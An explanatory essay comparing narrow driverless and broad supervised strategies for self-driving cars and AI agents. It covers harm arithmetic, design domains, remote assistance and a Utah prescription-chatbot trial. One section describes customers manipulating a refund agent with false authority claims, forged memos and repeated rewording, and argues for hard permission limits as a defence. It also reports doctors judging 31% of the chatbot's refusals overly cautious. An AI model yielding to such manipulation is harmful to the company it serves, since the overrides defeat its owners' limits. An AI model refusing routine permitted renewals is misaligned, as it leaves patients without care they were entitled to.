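# Full Autonomy in a Narrow Domain or Partial Autonomy in a Broad One: Two Product Strategies for Cars and AI Agents

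## The two strategies and how each limits harm

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task on its own for at least part of the time. Self-driving cars are the most familiar kind. A newer kind is AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Companies have released both while the systems still made mistakes, so they need a way to keep those mistakes from hurting people. A company can restrict where the system works and remove the human supervisor, or let the system work almost anywhere and keep the supervisor.

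A system's domain is the range of situations or tasks the company allows it to handle. A company using the narrow strategy starts with full autonomy in a small domain and then widens the domain. A company using the broad strategy starts with wide availability under human supervision and then reduces the supervision. Cars have the longest public record of both strategies, mostly from two American companies, Waymo and Tesla.

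Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Anyone in Dallas has been able to hail one since August 4, 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). On that date, Waymo was still testing at the Dallas Love Field airport terminals and had not begun driverless tests on the city's freeways, so passengers could cross town only on ordinary streets. Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to owners of private cars. They can use it almost anywhere, but must sit at the wheel, watch the road and correct the car's mistakes.

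A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI tried Waymo's taxis and Tesla's driving software in San Francisco in March 2024. The writer noticed no mistakes in more than two hours of Waymo rides, but had to intervene twice during a 45-minute drive in a Tesla. Tesla's software worked on every type of road, while Waymo's taxis avoided freeways at the time, so one Waymo trip took 28 minutes when a human taxi driver would have needed about 15. Both companies' software is now much newer, but customers still have to choose between a car that is unavailable for some trips and one they must supervise.

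### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

Engineers describe these products using terms from SAE International, a professional association whose standards the car industry uses. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to what appears on it, and who provides the fallback, meaning the response when the system fails or meets conditions it cannot handle.

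At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes. The person at the wheel does everything else, which includes watching the road, supervising the system and taking over at once when necessary. This is supervised driving, and Tesla's product for private owners belongs here. At Level 4 the system does all of the driving and also provides its own fallback. If something breaks, or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, the car has to bring itself to what SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling onto the shoulder, turning on its hazard lights and summoning roadside assistance. Anyone inside is a passenger with no duties. This is driverless operation, and Waymo's taxis belong here. (At Level 3, between them, nobody has to watch but a person must take over when the car asks.)

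A manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, and no test can measure that level. Under SAE International's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver. The Level 2 label therefore means that somebody must supervise the car, but it does not indicate how well people do so. By the same rule, a Level 4 design is still Level 4 when a test driver sits in the front seat.

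The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives an example in which the car may drive itself only when three conditions hold together: it is on a motorway, there are no pedestrians, and its speed is at most 60 km/h. If someone walks along the hard shoulder, the car is outside its ODD even though it is still on the motorway. A geofence, the map boundary outside which a vehicle will not drive itself, is therefore only one part of an ODD, although it is the part that customers see.

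SAE International expects a Level 4 feature to monitor the limits of its ODD and refuse to operate beyond them, whereas at Level 2 the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the system on.

### Four combinations of domain and supervision

According to SAE International, a higher level does not mean a more capable machine, though people often read the levels that way. It calls the division of work between person and system "orthogonal" to the conditions in which the system works, and the numbering combines the two into one scale for simplicity. Airport shuttles have run for decades with no driver, which puts them at Level 4, but they run on enclosed tracks where nothing can get in their way. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far better technology.

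Domain width and supervision can be combined in four ways. Waymo's Dallas taxis operate in a narrow domain without a supervisor, while Tesla's software for private owners operates in a wide domain with one. A narrow domain with a supervisor is also common, often as an early stage. Tesla's taxi service began with supervised rides in a fleet of 10 to 12 cars, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

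No company yet sells a car with a wide domain and no supervisor. The closest is Tesla's Cybercab, a two-door car without a steering wheel or pedals. In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) reported in October that Tesla hoped to deliver Cybercabs by the end of the year to customers who would not be able to use them. The Cybercabs that carry passengers belong to Tesla's taxi service and operate in particular cities.

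A company can therefore follow both strategies at once with different products. Tesla's taxis in Houston run inside a geofence (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*), while a private Tesla can drive through the city and beyond it with its owner watching.

### Where the contrast comes from

Efforts toward full automation tend to follow one of two incremental paths, according to *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015), a report from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body at the OECD. On one, manufacturers gradually improve the automation in conventional cars so that drivers can hand over more of the work. On the other, companies deploy vehicles with no human driver and gradually extend them to more settings. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith and Joakim Svensson of the truck maker Volvo Group, who were the main writers of the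 report, called these paths "something everywhere" and "everything somewhere". They admitted that the labels were simplistic, but researchers still use them. The report cites no earlier source for the pair, so the phrases probably originated there. Tafidis, Farah and colleagues (2021) called the choice between the two paths "the classic dilemma" of automated vehicles.

Smith and Svensson also described how a developer might pursue "everything somewhere". It would start on one carefully mapped route inside a corporate campus, at low speeds and in good weather, then expand to selected streets nearby, then to a handful of other towns, and later to higher speeds and more kinds of road. Waymo has roughly followed this course. It opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 on residential streets in the Phoenix suburbs, which Understanding AI describes as the easiest environment the company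 could find. By September 2026 it was serving 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

The International Transport Forum's forecast of who would choose each strategy has been less accurate. It expected traditional carmakers to pursue "something everywhere" and new entrants to pursue "everything somewhere". But Tesla, a new entrant, became the best-known company pursuing "something everywhere", and Google had started with that strategy before abandoning it.

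### Why Google dropped the supervisor

In the fall of 2012, Google's software could handle freeways well enough for people outside the project to try it. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. Volunteers from Google's staff drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged by hand, settled into a lane and switched the system on. The team told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention all the time. The volunteers signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

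The testers liked the product and soon stopped watching the road. One man turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. According to Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* (2019), another fell asleep at about 55 mph, even though Google had warned the testers that it would take the system away from anyone caught on camera breaking the rules. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, showed reporters films from 2013 and called them "pretty scary". In Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, Krafcik said drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around the car. A couple of days after the nap, the company gave up on designs that need human intervention.

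Waymo gives two further reasons. In outside studies, drivers needed between five and eight seconds to regain control safely, and some took as long as 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At highway speed, a car travels more than a quarter of a mile in 17 seconds. Google also wanted to carry people who cannot drive at all, which no supervised product can do.

This evidence is limited because Google published anecdotes and films but not how many volunteers looked away or for how long, and it told the story after committing to the rival strategy. But the test conditions favored attention more than conditions in most owners' cars will, since the testers worked for the company, had promised in writing to watch, and knew about the camera. That some still looked away is a fair reason to doubt that a warning in an owner's manual would do better.

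### What Tesla proposed instead

Tesla had already released its supervised system, Autopilot, when its chief executive made the case for it in *Master Plan, Part Deux* on July 20, 2016. Musk (2016) argued that partial autonomy, "when used correctly", was already much safer than a person driving alone, and that delaying it for fear of bad press or lawsuits would be "morally reprehensible". Meanwhile, the fleet would accumulate driving experience. Musk expected regulators around the world to require about 6 billion miles before approving true self-driving, and said the fleet was learning from just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, reaching the total would take about five and a half years, though Musk expected the fleet to grow. The goal was a car ten times safer than manual driving. Once regulators approved it, owners could sleep on the way to work and rent out their cars through a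 shared fleet when they didn't need them.

If a supervised system prevents deaths today, a company that waits for a perfect one lets those deaths happen. This moral argument is serious, but the evidence for it in 2016 was weak. Musk compared Autopilot with a national average of one death every 89 million miles and noted that Autopilot would soon have driven twice that distance. At the average rate, ordinary drivers would have had about two fatal accidents over the same mileage, too few to show whether a system is safer or more dangerous. The argument also depends on the condition "when used correctly". Google's volunteers had not used their system correctly, and Google had concluded that other people would not either.

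### The harm formula

The disagreement between the two companies fits into one line of arithmetic:

**harm rate = error rate within the domain × miss rate**

The error rate is the share of trips on which the system makes an error that will cause harm unless somebody stops it. The miss rate is the share of those errors that the supervisor fails to stop. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of trips that end in harm. This formula ignores differences in the severity of harm, but it shows what each strategy depends on.

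The narrow strategy lowers the error rate by excluding the situations in which the system errs most. With no supervisor, nobody stops the remaining errors, so the miss rate is 1. A Waymo car can stop and request advice from remote staff, but it does so only when its confidence is low, and it keeps control of its own driving. Because this assistance helps the car avoid some errors but can't stop those it makes with high confidence, it lowers the error rate and leaves the miss rate unchanged.

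An operator can also shrink the domain. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several of its taxis drove into sections closed for construction, and had begun to return to them by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Leaving the freeways immediately removed that kind of error from its service, whether or not its engineers had a fix. Operators usually expand the domain, however. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Each addition brings new situations into the domain, and the error rate stays low only if the software can already handle them.

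On the broad path, the company accepts a higher error rate because the domain includes hard situations, and it relies on the supervisor to keep the miss rate low. The harder those situations are, the lower the miss rate has to be.

An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose that 20% of trips are hard and 80% are easy, and that a system makes a dangerous error on 1 in 100 hard trips and 1 in 100,000 easy ones. If the company offers it for easy trips only, with no supervisor, the harm rate is 1 in 100,000. If the company offers it for every trip, the error rate is

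0.2 × 1/100 + 0.8 × 1/100,000 = 0.002008,

or about 1 in 500. To bring the harm rate back down to 1 in 100,000, the supervisor may miss only 0.00001 ÷ 0.002008 of the errors, which is about 1 in 200.

| Trips offered (invented figures) | Error rate | Miss rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy trips, no supervisor | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| All trips, no supervisor | about 1 in 500 | 1 | about 1 in 500 |
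| All trips, supervisor misses 1 error in 20 | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All trips, supervisor misses 1 error in 200 | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 100,000 |

A supervisor who catches 19 errors out of 20 prevents most of the harm, but the supervised product is still ten times as dangerous per trip as the restricted one. If engineers cut the software's errors on hard trips to 1 in 1,000, the supervisor could miss about 1 error in 20 and the product would still be as safe as the restricted one. This assumes that people watch a car that seldom errs as closely as one that errs often.

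The restricted service also has a weakness, because the company has to know in advance which trips are easy. It could misjudge a trip if, for example, a construction crew is working today on a freeway that was open yesterday. In the example above, hard trips are a fifth of the total but produce more than 99% of the errors, so the harm rate doubles if one in every thousand trips accepted as easy turns out to be hard. If one in a hundred does, the rate rises elevenfold, to about 1 in 9,000.

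Most people will still make the trips that the restricted service turns down, and will drive themselves. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that a person driving alone causes harm on 1 hard trip in 10,000. Across all trips, with the driverless car taking the easy ones and people driving the hard ones, the harm rate is then about 1 in 36,000. A supervised system that handles every trip has to match only that rate. This is closer to the comparison that Musk had in mind, and it is the right one for a regulator who cares about the total number of people hurt on the roads. It makes the supervisor's task easier but still demanding, since the person at the wheel can now miss only about 1 error in 70.

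## What counts as a narrow domain and as full autonomy

The harm formula treats a domain as a fixed set of trips and a supervisor as either present or absent. Real products are harder to classify. A self-driving taxi can encounter conditions its engineers didn't list when they defined its domain, and a car with no one in the driver's seat may still get advice from someone in another country.

### Specifying and monitoring a car's domain

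A car has to be able to check each condition in its ODD. It can easily compare its position with a map, read a clock and measure its own speed. Other checks depend on the same sensors and software that it uses to drive. To notice a pedestrian on the hard shoulder or judge that rain has become too heavy, the car has to interpret sensor data, and it can get this wrong. It can therefore enforce a geofence much more reliably than a rule about weather or pedestrians.

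Waymo explained how it defines its operational design domain (ODD) at a safety conference a few days before July 4, 2026. According to Validas, a firm that advises companies on safety engineering, Waymo describes road types, speed ranges, weather, times of day and traffic characteristics in abstract terms, so that it can reuse the same specification in many cities instead of writing a new ODD for every neighborhood or special event. But an abstract description leaves out local and temporary details, such as a street closed for one evening. Validas thinks it is harder to recognize during a drive that conditions no longer match the ODD than to define the ODD. The firm sells help with this problem, so it has a reason to stress it.

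A company can refuse a trip that would cross the geofence before it starts. If the car reaches a limit during a ride, for example because fog comes down, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over. Companies rely on the same response when a car loses contact with its remote staff. In letters to a US senator, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to stop, and Nuro, another developer, wrote that its cars come to a safe state automatically. Pulling over works as long as there is somewhere out of the way to stop.

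### The San Francisco fireworks

On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for a fireworks display on the Golden Gate Bridge. As the crowds left, dozens of Waymo taxis got stuck in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), some stalled in the road, and others ran out of power and needed a tow. One taxi drove over a lit firework with passengers inside, but nobody was hurt.

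No public account suggests that the taxis had left their geofence, the area where Waymo allowed them to drive, but traffic barely moved and many people nearby had lost phone service. A car can refuse to cross a known boundary before anyone depends on it, but the taxis in the Presidio were already in the jam, so any that stopped driving became another obstacle.

Help also ran short when many cars needed it. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car with no connection can't get help, and that Waymo has too few remote assistants to free 100 cars at once. In February, Waymo (2026) had about 70 on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be enough when cars run into trouble independently, but a citywide event causes the same problem for many cars at once.

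These conditions were arguably foreseeable in part. The date and place of the fireworks were public, so Waymo could have closed the Presidio to its taxis for the evening. The size of the jam was harder to predict. Barmann (2026) reported in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that more people came than expected, many in their own cars, so Waymo's taxis were only one of several causes.

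Once an operator has seen a condition like this, it can write it into the ODD as a known boundary. But customers then lose the service on the nights when the city is busiest. Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who helped name the two strategies, argued in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) that keeping driverless cars away from big events could only be a short-term solution, because janitors and emergency room staff still have to travel. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California to require a working manual override and proof that the cars can handle large-scale incidents.

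### The equivalent of a domain for an AI agent

A company can also limit what an AI agent works on, though not by streets or weather as it can with a car. The table lists five kinds of limit, using the example of an invented customer-support agent that only gives refunds.

| Part of the domain | What the company decides | Refund-only support agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which actions the agent can take at all | Look up an order, issue a refund |
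| Permissions | How far each tool reaches | Up to $50 per order, and only on the logged-in customer's orders |
| Data | What the agent can read | That customer's orders and the refund policy |
| Task types | Which requests the agent should accept | Refund requests only |
| Instruction-givers | Whose requests the agent should act on | The company and the logged-in customer |

Tools, permissions and data resemble a geofence because ordinary software can check them exactly. Task types are more like weather because recognizing them takes interpretation. In many products, the AI model itself interprets whether a message is really a refund request. The people who can give instructions fall in between. Software can verify who has logged in, but agents also read emails, web pages and documents, any of which may contain instructions from a stranger.

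An agent with very few tools can still have a great deal of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can only use a calculator but runs continuously in the background, doing large numbers of unsupervised calculations. It has more autonomy than an agent that can do more kinds of things with its many tools but stops to ask for the user's opinion.

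### Why permissions hold better than written instructions

Suppose the company gives the refund agent a tool that can refund any amount on any order, and adds a written instruction never to refund more than $50. The model receives both that instruction and the customer's messages as text, and chooses its next action based on both. A customer can claim to be a manager, paste in a forged memo about a new policy, or reword the same request a hundred times. The company can train the model to resist and test it on thousands of such messages, but it can't test every message someone might type.

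Even a low failure rate is a problem when someone can easily make many attempts. If the instruction fails against one in 1,000 manipulative messages (an invented figure), someone who sends 5,000 can expect about five to succeed, and nothing caps the size of the resulting refunds.

Now suppose the company builds the limit into the payment system. The tool accepts an order number, checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and rejects any refund above $50. A customer may still talk the model into requesting $5,000, but the payment system will decline the request because the conversation isn't part of its input. To get past this limit, an attacker has to find a fault in a small program with few inputs and fixed rules, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a language model.

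But permissions can enforce only what a program can check. The payment system can verify the amount and whose order it is, but not whether the vase arrived broken. Dishonest customers will still get some refunds of up to $50, so the company needs to limit the number of refunds per customer. It must also set the permissions correctly, because a tool that can edit the customer's account as well as issue refunds may offer a way around the cap.

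A car has less of this problem because its passengers contribute little to its decisions. A Waymo passenger can choose a destination but can't change how the car interprets a traffic light.

### A coding agent, an eye test and a prescription service

A coding agent confined to one repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history) is narrow in one sense, since permissions can stop it from changing any other project. But its range of tasks is still very wide, because a repository can hold almost any kind of program. Its effects may also spread beyond the repository. If the company publishes every change automatically, a faulty edit reaches customers within minutes. If the agent can run code on a machine with internet access, it can send private data elsewhere. A narrow version would run the code in an isolated environment and require a separate check before each change is released.

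Whether someone can undo a mistake matters too. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts a coding agent's commits to a repository as reversible, unlike the control commands an agent sends to an industrial chemical process. The code itself can be restored to an earlier version, but that does not undo a data leak the faulty version has already caused.

Automated screening for diabetic eye disease has a much narrower domain. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, analyzes photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. The trade magazine Retinal Physician described it as the first device with US marketing authorization to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. If the photographs are good enough, the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy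 and should see an eye specialist, or that the test is negative and the patient should return in 12 months.

Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* limits the test to people aged 22 or older who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. Pregnant patients and anyone who reports blurred vision or floaters are outside the domain. The *Indications for Use* form from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, sets similar patient conditions for EyeArt, a rival system, and names three cameras. This kind of software judges only photographs, so nothing a patient says can change its result.

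People still have to enforce some of these limits. The software can reject a poor photograph, but clinic staff have to ask about pregnancy and symptoms. People are also more likely to catch some errors than others. A specialist should examine everyone with a positive result and will probably catch a false alarm. A patient whose disease the software misses may go a year without another test. For those errors the miss rate is close to 1, as it is for a driverless taxi.

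Prescription renewal in Utah is the least settled of these cases. The state has waived some of its rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, can test an AI chatbot that renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in JAMA Health Forum, puts the number of eligible drugs at 192, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

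The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how a renewal works. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The database can confirm that a prescription exists, but a patient can still leave out a new symptom. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, the state weighed whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the trial. Restricting an agent's data usually limits the harm it can do, but here more data might make its decisions safer.

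Outside testers who tried to break the system found potential weaknesses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that "hard stops" prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled drugs. This fits the case for permissions, because a person who lies skillfully to the chatbot might get an ordinary drug renewed, but a properly enforced block on controlled drugs does not depend on the chatbot detecting the lie. However, this is only one trial, and it did not compare the two kinds of limit directly.

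The domain is narrow, but the chatbot was not yet working alone seven months into the trial. Doctors still had to authorize every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October Utah had pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

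The first five months of results give a rough idea of what those doctors were catching. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time, so neither accepted about 3 in 100. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. Disagreement also doesn't mean that a renewal would have caused harm, and in the trial's early months Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most.

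Accounts of the next phase differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample of decisions, while Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, describes a retrospective review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Either way, a patient could have the medicine before a doctor looked at the decision. The review could still reveal faults in the system but would no longer stop each error before it reached a patient.

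Doctors judged 31% of the chatbot's decisions not to approve a renewal "overly cautious", and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can adjust the system to approve more. The chatbot would then handle a wider set of cases alone, even if the list of drugs stayed the same.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

Driverless taxis also get human help, and how much this affects their autonomy depends on what the helpers do. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, but the vehicle still drives itself. In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link. The remote driver has to see the road without much delay, and the car has no driver if the link fails.

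Waymo told Senator Markey that it uses only remote assistance. In an ambiguous situation, a remote assistant might check whether someone is still inside the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives and can also reject the advice. Waymo wrote that these requests are not designed to help avoid collisions. About half of its remote assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in the United States.

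Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, specially trained staff can prompt it to move off the road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla gives the remote staff of its taxi service more control. These staff, based in Austin and Palo Alto, respond when the car or a passenger asks for help. They can advise the car, change its path or move it a short distance forward or backward. As a last resort they can drive it themselves, but they can take control only at 2 mph or less and can't exceed 10 mph. Tesla says this is meant to get a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. This is remote driving, though it seems of little use for preventing a crash at normal speed.

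Neither company revealed how often its cars need help. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies he asked refused to disclose this. Waymo's other figures can be used to calculate a rough upper limit on the help its cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the taxis make about 400,000 trips a week, so remote assistants can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average trip. That is too little time for them to drive most trips remotely. But if each answer takes ten seconds, they could still help about ten times per trip, so the limit is little help in estimating how often the cars get stuck.

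Senator Markey's staff argue that when a car suddenly needs guidance in a dangerous situation, even a delay of milliseconds matters. If so, remote assistants would be part of the car's emergency response, which Waymo denies. One incident casts some doubt on the companies' assurances. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The senator's office asked whether a slow connection was to blame but offered no evidence that it was. The incident shows that remote help can cause errors as well as prevent them, and that a car may follow bad advice.

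### A test for full autonomy

A useful test for full autonomy is whether a product can stay safe without a person reacting within seconds. If it can't, somebody has to pay attention the whole time, and the product is supervised, whatever the company calls it. A fully autonomous product can still get help from a person when one becomes available. Ruling out all human help would be a less useful test, because no current robotaxi service would qualify.

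Tesla's software for private owners fails this test, since the person at the wheel must be ready to correct it at any moment. Waymo's taxis pass if they work as Waymo describes. Tesla's taxis without a safety driver also pass if, as Tesla says, remote staff step in only after a car has stopped or nearly stopped. Outsiders can't fully verify either account while the companies keep their records of remote help private.

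The jam in the Presidio is a harder case. No one had to react within seconds to prevent a crash, so the taxis pass the test. But they needed help within minutes to avoid blocking a road, and many did not get it. A car can be autonomous enough to protect its passengers and still need people's help to avoid obstructing traffic or delaying a fire engine.

The same test applies to a support agent that hands hard cases to staff. Suppose a customer asks the agent for a $400 refund, and it replies that an employee will decide tomorrow. No money moves until then, so safety does not depend on the employee reacting quickly. If the agent paid the $400 at once and gave an employee one minute to cancel, it would fail the test, and the employee would have much the same job as the driver of a supervised car.

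If the agent decides which hard cases to hand to staff, the staff, like Waymo's remote assistants, never see the cases in which the agent is confidently wrong. Its error rate on the cases it keeps must therefore be low enough to be safe without their help.

The first phase of the Utah trial shows a gap in the test. Nobody has to react within seconds, since the doctor can take an hour over a renewal, but every renewal still needs a doctor's approval. A fully autonomous system must therefore also be able to finish ordinary cases without waiting for approval. How many cases count as ordinary is a separate question. An agent that passed nine in ten requests to staff could be fully autonomous on the rest, but the company would have automated very little.

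### Three frameworks for agent autonomy

Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy for AI agents, some of which borrow from the SAE levels for cars. Feng and colleagues base theirs on the user's role, which changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as the agent's autonomy increases. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and does the work. An approver is involved only when the consequences are serious, and an observer can do little more than shut the agent down.

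Feng and colleagues illustrate the autonomy scale with an agent that helps a user research the economic impact of generative AI. Its model, tools and computer stay the same at every level. At the first level, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At the second, the two divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At the third, the agent does the research, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over directly. Since only the design of the interaction changes, they conclude that autonomy is the developer's decision, separate from the agent's capabilities.

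This works well when the person who makes a request also supervises the result. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In Utah, that is the patient, but a doctor approves the renewal. Likewise, a customer who wants a refund is the agent's user but doesn't really supervise it. For such products, the scale would have to describe the staff's role as well as the user's.

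*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks and settings it can deal with). The autonomy scale adapts the SAE levels, while generality has its own scale. On these scales, the narrow path keeps autonomy high and raises generality, and the broad path keeps generality high and raises autonomy.

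A product's domain depends on what the company permits it to do, even when the product is built from a general-purpose model with broader abilities. The model inside the refund agent may be able to write poetry and software, but the agent's domain is still narrow because the company lets it do neither.

In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil proposed giving each system one rating for what it can do, from C1 to C5, and another for what the organization allows it to do, from A1 to A5. They compare this to employment, where someone may be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval. The capability rating limits the autonomy rating, so a C3 system can have at most A3 autonomy. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, reviewers lower the level until the risk is acceptable. A system that is too risky even at A1 must be redesigned.

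The allowed levels also have informal names. At A3 ("eyes on"), people supervise an agent that carries out workflows, and its actions need approval, a way to reverse them or another way to limit the damage. At A4 ("mind on"), people set goals and limits in advance but do not approve individual steps. At A5 ("mind off"), they set only policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

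Of the three frameworks, this one comes closest to a procedure a company could follow, but it fits very narrow systems poorly. It gives pattern-recognition models as an example of C1, which limits them to A1, where a person starts each task and directly corrects any mistake. The eye-screening software seems to belong there, since it analyzes photographs when clinic staff submit them. But those staff may have no training in eye care, and they can't correct a wrong negative result because they have no way to recognize it. The levels combine independence with the size of the task, so a system that does one small job without expert review gets the lowest autonomy rating. An organization using the framework for such a system would have to record separately that nobody reviews its negative results.

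## Whether people can supervise a general-purpose system

On the broad path, a person has to stop the errors the system still makes. In the earlier invented example, that person could miss only about 1 error in 200 for the product to be as safe as the restricted one.

To stop an error, the supervisor must be watching when it happens, recognize it as an error and have enough time to act. The chance of stopping it is the product of the chances of meeting each condition. A supervisor who meets each one 95% of the time stops about 86% of errors (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) and misses 1 in 7. To miss only 1 in 200, the supervisor would have to meet each condition about 99.8% of the time. The supervisor also has to stay this alert as the company improves the software and errors become rarer.

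### The ironies of automation

Psychologists studied how people supervise automated industrial plants decades before anyone sold a car that could steer itself. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a plant can add to the problems of its human operators. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operators mostly to watch the machinery and take over when it fails, even though automation makes people worse at both tasks.

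Operators who no longer control a plant by hand lose their skill at it, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. An operator who has to take over suddenly also has no time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect unlikely faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

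A supervisor also has to know what correct behavior looks like. A computer can decide faster than a person and consider more factors, so the operator can't check each decision in real time. Bainbridge thought operators could only judge at a "meta-level" whether the computer's decisions seemed acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has little basis for overruling it.

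Supervision gets harder as the domain widens, though less so for cars than for AI agents. Most licensed drivers can recognize bad driving on almost any road. Someone who uses an agent for both bookkeeping and database work has to know both subjects well enough to spot a mistake, and may be using the agent because they lack that knowledge.

Vigilance experiments measure how attention fades over time. Psychologists have also found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. For example, someone checking X-ray images of luggage is more likely to overlook a weapon if hardly any bags contain one. After many bags without weapons, people tend to search each image for less time and decide more readily that it shows no weapon.

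This matters because companies keep improving their software. Suppose, with the same invented figures as before, that a system makes a dangerous error on 1 trip in 500 and its supervisor misses 1 error in 20, so 1 trip in 10,000 ends in harm. If engineers make the errors ten times rarer and the supervisor stays just as alert, harm also becomes ten times rarer. But if the supervisor now misses half of the errors, the harm rate is still 1 in 10,000, and if the supervisor stops watching, it doubles to 1 in 5,000. A sufficiently reliable system would be safe with no supervisor, but until a system reaches that point, improving its software can make it more dangerous if the supervisor pays less attention as a result.

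Bainbridge advised against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it.

### Whether drivers keep watching

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US car insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to study drivers over a month with a supervised system. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead. After a month they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. (IIHS corrected these figures after it found errors in the coding of the video.)

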